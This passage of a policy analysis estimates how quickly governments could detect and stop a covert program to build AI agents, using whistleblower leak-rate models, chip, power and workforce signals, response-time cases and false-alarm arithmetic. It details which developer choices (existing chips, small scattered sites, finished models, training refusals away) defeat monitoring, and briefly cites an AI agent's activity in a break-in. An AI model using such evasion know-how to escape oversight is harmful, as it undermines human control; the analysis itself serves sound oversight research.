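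Biopreparat employed roughly 30,000 people. At Grimes's lowest leak rate, a group of that size has an 83 percent chance of exposure within fifteen and a half years, so Pasechnik's timing is unsurprising. At the highest rate, exposure would almost certainly have come within the first few years. The case suggests that a police state with many loyal or frightened employees can keep the leak rate near the low end, though many of the 30,000 probably never knew the program's full purpose.

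If confirmation takes six months, as it did for Natanz, and the response takes three, an informant has to speak at least nine months before the agent is ready. That deadline falls between month 6 and month 27 for a developer starting with an empty site, and three to eight months before the program begins for one that already has a base model.

### Protection for AI company staff

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report catastrophic risks or breaches of the act. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

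The act has gaps that matter for a covert program. It applies only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so it may not protect an engineer who trains an agent. It also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or independent evaluators. A tools-only rule would partly close these gaps by making a covert agent program illegal, because California's general labour law already protects employees who report a breach of the law to a government agency.

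Informants can report directly to the European Union's AI Office, which oversees the largest models and opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025. Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower rules have also covered breaches of its AI Act. They normally require an authority to acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the informant what it is doing about it within three months, or six in justified cases. Three months is half the time needed to confirm Natanz, but the authority only has to give feedback by then and need not have confirmed the report.

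### The dismissals at OpenAI

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI accused them of breaking its rules for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The three denied this in a letter they published on 8 October, and OpenAI defended the dismissals the next day (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026).

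OpenAI says that an investigation found clear violations, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company has not said publicly what the violations were. Korbak says the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He says that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety before its near-term interests. The letter described how he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

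OpenAI reportedly fired three safety researchers after checking their personal phones. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company found they had switched on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research and was one of the three outside investigators of the break-in. The company suspected a leak of model designs (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, 2026). The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

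Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company has good reasons to guard its model designs, and shortly before the dismissals the police had arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of bugging a room where executives met. Either way, other employees have learned that a private chat with an outside safety researcher can get them fired. The three fear that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, an employee will need more courage and a channel that leaves no suspicious traces on a phone, so the second and third steps will take longer, though nobody has measured this effect.

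Months before the July break-in, two employees told executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that slowing the tests down would put the release schedule at risk. Twenty House Democrats described this exchange in a letter to OpenAI on 29 October, citing the *New York Times*. If "months" means at least two, the letter came more than five months after the warning. As with Whitehurst, the employees had learned of the problem, decided to speak and found someone to tell, but the people they told had reasons not to act.

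None of these employees reported a covert program. An employee who did might fear prosecution as well as dismissal, and in an authoritarian state, prison or worse.

### Fewer people, and less willing to talk

In Grimes's model, the chance of exposure for a small group is nearly proportional to N × p, the number of people times the leak rate per person, so halving everyone's willingness to talk has the same effect as halving the team. Suppose a developer that once needed 200 people to build an agent now needs only 20 because AI systems carry out most of the research, and fear of dismissal halves the leak rate. Starting from Grimes's highest rate, the chance of exposure within a year falls from 4.7 percent to 0.24 percent. The team sizes and the halving are invented, but the two effects would multiply with other numbers too.

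A small team can also be more loyal, because a manager who needs only five specialists, rather than 200, can choose people who believe in the project instead of having to accept some who might object. A small team also has fewer support staff, and so fewer insiders like those who exposed Grimes's three cases.

Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems that refuse to help violate an international agreement, and think this is probably feasible for systems like those of 2024 after a few years of research. A refusal would slow the developer down but would not alert anyone, so it would not replace a missing informant. A developer with its own base model or an open-weight one could also train the refusal away, or never put it in.

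Grimes's rates may be too low for AI companies, whose employees talk to outsiders fairly often, as the early press reports about GPT-6.1 Astra suggest. But those employees were discussing a lawful product, and the leak rate for a prohibited one is unknown. For a team of 20 to have an even chance of exposure within a year, p in Grimes's formula would have to be about 5.7 percent, more than 200 times his highest estimate.

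### Rewards and direct access to inspectors

Rewards could raise p. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million. An enforcer of a tools-only rule could offer a similar reward, along with immunity for participants who come forward early. Immunity may matter more, since the people who know most have usually broken the rule themselves. It might also make team members trust one another less, because only the first to report would be safe.

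Rewards also attract false reports. Mulligan expects AI to tempt people who have plausible job titles and want extra income into selling invented intelligence. A company could also falsely accuse a rival to get inspectors into the rival's laboratory. Paying only after inspectors confirm the violation would discourage most fabricators, but not a company that wants to harm a rival.

The best-placed informants may be motivated by concern about safety rather than by money. Mulligan thinks some AI workers would care more about developing AI safely than about national rivalry. If so, an inspectorate known for acting on safety concerns might receive reports that a foreign intelligence service would not. It could also approach people directly, for example through regular private interviews with the few hundred researchers critical to frontier AI.

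A direct line to inspectors with the power to enter a building would shorten each of the last three steps. The employee would know whom to call, and the inspector would understand the subject and could begin corroborating the report with a visit.

Suppose a developer with a base model needs six months to finish its agent, and an employee reports it after one month. If inspectors confirm the report in two weeks and the government takes three months to respond, the margin before the agent is finished is 6 − 1 − 0.5 − 3 = 1.5 months. If confirmation takes six months, as it did at Natanz, the margin is 6 − 1 − 6 − 3 = −4 months. All the numbers except the Natanz delay are assumptions, and the result depends on an employee speaking within weeks, which neither Buxtun nor Pasechnik did.

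If a state runs the program, the inspectorate would have to be foreign or international, and the state would try to keep the program's staff away from the inspectors. Baker and colleagues outline ways to protect whistleblowers from state suppression, and propose that reports be narrow and not public. Mulligan argues that meeting an informant in person is becoming riskier because AI can search footage from cheap cameras and drones for signs of secret contact. He still expects human sources to become more valuable, since AI will also fill other channels with false information.

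## Which signals arrive in time

The table below gives the warning margin for each signal from each of the four starting points. Figures are in months unless the table gives another unit, and all margins assume a three-month response. A dash means the developer can skip the step that would leave the trace.

| Signal | When it first arises | Lag | Empty site | Chips held | Base model held | Finished model held | Basis of the lag |
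|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip order | month 6 on an empty site, otherwise day 1 | 4–12 | −6 to 23 | – | −14 to −1 | – | borrowed (one smuggling case) |
| Construction | finished roof | 2–6 | −1 to 12 | – | – | – | borrowed (Colossus and Natanz) |
| Power use, declared site | start of pretraining | 1 day | 0 to 9 | 0 to 9 | untested | – | measured in simulations |
| Power use, scattered small sites | start of pretraining | 0.5–2 | −1 to 7 | −1 to 7 | almost never found | – | calculated from assumed inspections |
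| Workforce data | month 6 on an empty site, otherwise day 1 | 2–8 | −2 to 25 | −7 to 10 | −10 to 1 | −11 to −4 | borrowed |
| Research paper | start of training | 21–35 | −35 to −12 | −35 to −12 | −38 to −21 | – | borrowed (one open project) |
| Requests to another company's model | 1–6 months before first use | 1 | −3 to 2 | −3 to 2 | −3 to 2 | – | assumed |
| Informant | unpredictable | 12 from the start of the program | 0 to 21 | −11 to 0 | −14 to −9 | −15 to −14 | borrowed (company fraud) |
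| The agent's own activity | first use | 4–11 days | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | measured (one break-in) |
| Product release | 1.4 months or more after first use | 0 | −4.4 at best | −4.4 at best | −4.4 at best | −4.4 at best | assumed |

Each range runs from the fastest program paired with the longest lag to the slowest program paired with the shortest lag, so most real programs would fall in between. For construction, the shortest lag is the two to three months outsiders took to notice Colossus, and the longest is the six months that confirmation took at Natanz. For scattered sites, the lag is the time inspectors would need to have a 50% chance of finding the first one.

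Some of these margins are too favourable. A power meter at a declared site can show within a day that training is under way, but this is a warning only if the run breaks a rule. No inspection program exists to search scattered sites. The workforce lag covers only the time until the data reach a client, before anyone has recognised or confirmed a sign of a covert program.

Seven of the ten signals can give timely warning of a program that starts with an empty site, and chip orders and workforce data can do so with about two years to spare. For a developer that already has a base model, only workforce data and requests to another company's model have a positive margin, and only if the program takes more than four or five months. Spending a month checking the workforce data would eliminate its margin, and the developer may not need to send requests to another company's model. An informant who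 spoke in the first weeks could give earlier warning than either signal, but judging by the fraud figures, few people speak so soon. No signal gives timely warning of a program that starts with a finished model.

### How long governments take to respond

The three-month response time is an assumption. In that time, leaders have to satisfy themselves that the finding is sound and decide what to do, and someone has to carry out the decision. These cases give some idea of how long that takes.

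| Case | Evidence | Action | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missiles in Cuba | analysts identify them on 15 October 1962 | naval blockade begins on 24 October 1962 | 9 days |
| Chang Guang satellites | press report in April 2026 | American sanctions on 8 May 2026 | 8–37 days |
| Iran's enrichment site at Fordow | public accusation on 25 September 2009 | inspectors enter in late October 2009 | 1 month |
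| Syria's secret reactor | Israel obtains photographs in March 2007 | Israeli air strike on 6 September 2007 | 6 months |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | inspectors see it in February 2003 | first UN sanctions in December 2006 | 46 months |

In the Cuban case, President Kennedy learned of the missiles the day after analysts identified them. He and his advisers debated for six days, and the navy needed two more days to set up the blockade. The threat was close to American territory, and the government was willing to act without waiting for the United Nations.

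The Syrian case took longer, partly because the evidence was incomplete. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor, but had low confidence that it was part of a weapons program, since they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. President Bush declined to bomb it, and Israel struck alone. Leaders who know that a secret data centre exists, but not what its chips are training, would have the same reason to hesitate.

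Sanctions over Natanz took almost four years because governments tried diplomacy first. Diplomacy had some success, since Iran agreed in October 2003 to suspend enrichment.

These times may understate how long governments usually take to respond. All five cases ended in action, and there is no response time to record when a government learns of a violation and does nothing. The starting dates are also uncertain. American agencies had watched Fordow for years before the public accusation, and the United States may have known about Chang Guang's work before the press did.

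*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes enforcement that starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions and can escalate to disrupting a project by other means. The mildest steps may well be too slow here, since sanctions don't stop a training run immediately. Bureaucracy could add further delay. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* imagines a 200-person American agency handling a suspicious new training technique alongside complaints about biased models and harm to fish. The matter takes more than two months to reach the president, and by then other companies have copied the technique.

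R is plausibly one to six months for a secret site abroad, and years if the response depends on the UN Security Council. At a declared laboratory, a domestic regulator that already had the power to suspend work might act within a week, though this is an assumption. A one-week response would add about 2.75 months to every margin in the first table. For a developer with a base model, the margin for requests to another company's model would then be roughly 0 to 5 months instead of −3 to 2.

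### The chance of a timely warning

The margins show what is possible, but not how likely it is. A simple model gives a rough idea. Suppose that analysts have the same chance of discovering a program in every month it runs, and that half of all programs come to light within *m* months. The share still hidden after *t* months is then 2^(−t/m). A discovery is timely only if it comes at least R months before the agent is ready, so the chance of a timely warning is

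P = 1 − 2^(−(T − R)/m)

If a signal takes a median of 12 months to surface and a response takes one month, the chance that the signal arrives in time is about 74 percent for a 24-month program and 6 percent for a two-month one.

| Median lag | Response time | 24-month program | 6-month program | 2-month program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 months | 70% | 16% | 0% |
| 12 months | 1 month | 74% | 25% | 6% |
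| 12 months | 1 week | 75% | 28% | 10% |
| 6 months | 1 month | 93% | 44% | 11% |
| 3 months | 1 month | over 99% | 69% | 21% |
| 3 months | 1 week | over 99% | 74% | 33% |

Halving the detection lag helps a lot against a two-year program, while response time hardly matters. Both matter for a two-month program. A government that takes three months to respond cannot stop such a program however quickly analysts work, and one that takes a month would need a median detection lag of one month to have an even chance of stopping it.

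The model overestimates the chance of discovery in two ways. First, it assumes that a program can be visible from its first day. If nothing is visible for the first six months, the exponent becomes −(T − 6 − R)/12, and the chance for the 24-month program falls from 74 to 63 percent. Second, the model gives every program the same chance of discovery. Analysts would find the careless programs first, so those still undiscovered after a year would be mostly well hidden and less likely to be found in the second year.

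### Why several weak signals add less than expected

Analysts would watch many signals at once. If five signals each had a 20 percent chance of giving timely warning, and the chances were independent, the chance that at least one did so would be

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67 percent

But the chances are not independent, because a single choice by the developer can remove several signals. A developer that uses chips it already has, in a building it already owns, leaves no trace of purchases or construction. Koopmanschap and Barten think that combining independent methods raises the probability of detection, but their analysis shows that many of the methods depend on the facility's size. A smaller facility uses less power, needs less cooling, employs fewer people and leaves fewer documents.

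Suppose half of all developers hide carefully, and each signal has a 2 percent chance of exposing a careful developer and a 38 percent chance of exposing a careless one. The average is still 20 percent per signal, but the five signals together now expose 91 percent of the careless developers and 10 percent of the careful ones, or about 50 percent overall instead of 67. The careful developers are probably also the most capable of building a dangerous agent.

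The same mistake can make an innocent company look guilty. Suppose one company in 1,000 hides an agent program, and three signs (a large chip order, a steady electricity load and a burst of hiring) are each ten times as common among covert developers as among honest companies. If the signs were independent, seeing all three would multiply the odds of a hidden program by 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, giving about an even chance that the company is hiding one. But an honest company that opens a data centre is likely to show all three. If the second and third signs are only twice as common among covert developers once the first is present, the combined factor is 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, and the chance is about 4 percent.

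### Faster alarms and false alarms

Analysts can raise an alarm sooner by demanding less evidence. The data centre power detector described earlier multiplies the evidence from successive readings and raises an alarm when the product passes a threshold. An agency could do the same with its monthly findings about each organisation. If the evidence values are valid, the chance that an innocent organisation ever passes a threshold of K is at most 1/K.

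Suppose that the product triples each month a covert program runs, and that the agency watches 10,000 innocent organisations. Both figures are invented.

| Threshold | Months until the alarm | False alarms, at most | Margin for a six-month program, three-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1,000 | 0.9 months |
| 100 | 4.2 | 100 | −1.2 months |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 10 | −3.3 months |

Only the lowest threshold leaves time to act. But if the agency also watches five organisations that are hiding a program, as few as one in 200 alarms at that threshold would be correct, compared with one in three at the highest. The agency could not close laboratories because of alarms that are usually false, but it could send an inspector or ask for records, and reserve harsher measures for cases where those checks found evidence of a program.

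### Where published estimates disagree

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed estimates of whether a covert project could succeed, as part of its plan for a slowdown agreed between the United States and China. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, cites a colleague's median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's AI computing. The co-author estimates a risk of about 20 percent that a covert project overtakes the agreed one or gets close enough to force it to act. He considers a collapse of the agreement the bigger danger, because the team sees a roughly 50 percent chance that the agreement will break down or degrade significantly within ten years.

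A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes a lower figure from the scenario, which gives a covert project less than a 10 percent chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough. That figure applies to one scenario, while the 20 percent is the co-author's judgement across many possible scenarios and also counts projects that only come close. The scenario concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile, but the reader objects that China might gain from an agreement that slowed the United States even if its own covert project failed.

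In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, says that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. The missing 1.5 percent is three times the median above, but he presents it as the most that China could hide. The group calculates that a project with that many chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive lead. So the plan's safety depends on both inspectors finding a covert project and the project being slow. That slowness helps little under a tools-only rule, which a developer can break in weeks by building an agent far behind the frontier.

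MIRI's post on cheating is more optimistic about finding chips. It predicts that inspectors would locate the vast majority, and its guess is that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape. That number should fall over time as hidden chips wear out and inspections continue. The post also predicts that if the first inspections proved inadequate, worried governments would spend billions of dollars on better ones and accept more intrusive methods.

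The record of chip smuggling suggests more caution. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations provided evidence for nearly 300,000 of these, so if the central estimate is right, about 55 percent of the smuggled computing power had left no public evidence. Enforcement under MIRI's agreement would be much stricter, with inspectors in chip factories and data centres, so a smaller share of chips should go undetected.

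Even MIRI's lowest guess, 10,000 chips, is large for a tools-only rule, because that would be enough to run about 20 projects of INTELLECT-3's size at once.

Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if inspectors cannot find hidden sites, they monitor only the computing that developers choose to show. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that covert AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons programs, because chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and it needs relatively few chips.

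Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the size of the project each author has in mind. MIRI and the AI Futures Project ask whether a hidden project could reach superintelligence before anyone else, which would probably take many chips and several years. Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether inspectors can find a building, and conclude that smaller buildings are harder to find. None of these works gives a detection lag in months.

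### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

Better technology would shorten many of these lags, but governments might refuse to let inspectors use it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. To check that a declared run stays below a limit, inspectors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same data would show a rival how quickly the inspected country can mobilise computing power and which sites support military work.

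Daley argues that these problems make one another worse. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI analysis can find violations in less data, but it also extracts more secrets from that data, including from records collected years earlier.

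His historical example is the negotiation over a ban on all nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so either number would have left some doubt, and how much to accept was a political decision. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

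Daley's main remedy is to design monitoring to reveal whether a site complies and as little else as possible, and to let the inspected country check what inspectors collected. He also wants joint technical tests before negotiating positions harden. Scientists spent two decades on such tests for the later comprehensive nuclear test ban, and he thinks that would be too slow for AI.

A government that enforces a tools-only rule at home would avoid the problem of rival states, though companies would still worry about trade secrets. Daley writes that inspectors have "information, not a warning" if they detect a prohibited run only after the developer has trained and copied the model. This applies to both domestic and international enforcement.

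### Ways to widen the margin

A government can shorten the detection lag, lengthen the program or respond faster.

| Measure | Effect on the margin | Main cost | Helps if the developer only post-trains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster collection | shortens L by days to months | money; more data on lawful companies | very little |
| Resident auditors | shorten L to weeks (assumed) | access to trade secrets | yes, at declared laboratories |
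| Acting on preparations | removes much of the confirmation delay | more innocent companies disrupted | partly |
| Limits on chips | lengthen T, perhaps by a decade | lawful computing lost | hardly |
| Enforced waits | lengthen T by 2–3 months | later products | only at declared laboratories |
| Powers agreed in advance | cut R from months to days | mistaken shutdowns | yes, once analysts have found the program |

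Faster collection helps most where checks are now rare. Replacing yearly visits with monthly ones would cut the average wait from six months to two weeks. It would also require roughly twelve times as many inspectors and give the agency more data on lawful companies. But a developer that only post-trains a model leaves few records to collect, and collecting them sooner does not make them easier to interpret.

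If auditors inside a declared laboratory confirmed a violation within two to four weeks and the response took three months, the margin for a developer with a base model would be −3 to 2.5 months. Such audits would require companies to show outsiders their most valuable methods, and the auditors would need enough expertise to recognise what they saw.

Acting on preparations means stopping a project before anyone has proved that it is building an agent. In the Gatekeeper smuggling case, confirmation may have come as much as eight months after the first seizure. For a program that starts with an empty site, acting on the seizure instead of waiting for confirmation would raise the lowest margin for a chip order from −6 to 2 months. But one mislabelled shipment is weak evidence, and a government that acted on every such shipment would disrupt many lawful businesses.

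Rules can make some preparations a violation in themselves. MIRI suggests that developers report every training run above 10²² FLOP, including the code, so that inspectors can check whether it uses only approved methods. If the rule covered post-training, it would have caught INTELLECT-3. DeepSWE's final run would have been a borderline case because, assuming 16-bit arithmetic, it took about 0.3 × 10²² FLOP if the chips ran at 10 percent utilisation and 1.3 × 10²² at 40 percent. Researchers would need approval before trying a new method at that scale, and the rule would still miss runs on chips that inspectors do not know about.

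*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes sting operations against researchers willing to join a covert project and chip owners willing to supply one. These could expose a developer before its program starts, which would make s negative. They would work even against a small project, as long as it needed to recruit or buy from strangers. They might also draw in people who would otherwise have done nothing.

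Limits on chips could lengthen a program far more than any other measure. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a country that broke an agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild its AI infrastructure if existing chips and the factories that make them were gone, but little time if the chips were still in place. The draft agreement still lets countries keep monitored chips, to preserve the benefits of existing AI.

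The reader who imagined the slow agency proposes dismantling the supply chain, and estimates that rebuilding it and training new frontier models would take 10 to 20 years. He expects a large stock market crash, at most about twice as bad as the one the AI Futures Project's plan would cause. He also thinks espionage would have a more than 70 percent chance of uncovering a covert project in such a world. One scenario author replies that 100,000 hidden chips would give their owner a much bigger advantage if nobody else had any.

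A limit on chips would have to be extremely low to slow post-training. Reducing DeepSWE's 64 chips to 16 would lengthen its final run by only 18 days. If training methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after a year to have the same effect.

An enforced wait between two stages of development gives inspectors more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined legislation for frontier laboratories that included a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. A tools-only rule could require a similar wait between the end of post-training and a model's first use, so that auditors could test whether it is an agent. This would delay every lawful product by two to three months. A covert developer would ignore the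 wait, so it helps only where auditors can see whether the laboratory is already using the model.

Governments can respond faster only if they agree in advance on what counts as a serious violation and what its consequences will be. Daley recommends a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, with consequences that start with closer inspection and can extend to lost market access. The AI Futures Project suggests a more drastic arrangement in case its agreement collapses. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its new ones in Canada, where neither could defend them against the other. Each would destroy its own chips before its rival could seize them. That would make a fast shutdown more likely, but both countries would have to put a very expensive industry within reach of their main rival.

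Some of these measures work well together at a declared laboratory. If auditors confirm a violation within two to four weeks and the regulator can suspend work within another week, the margin for a developer with a base model is about 0 to 5 months. A wait of 60 to 90 days before first use would raise the margin to roughly 2 to 8 months, if auditors could enforce the wait.

A secret site with a few dozen chips would have no auditor to notice the work and nobody to enforce a wait. Analysts would depend mainly on human sources. Scher and Thiergart think governments could have these sources ready in less than a year, but the sources might not know about the program.
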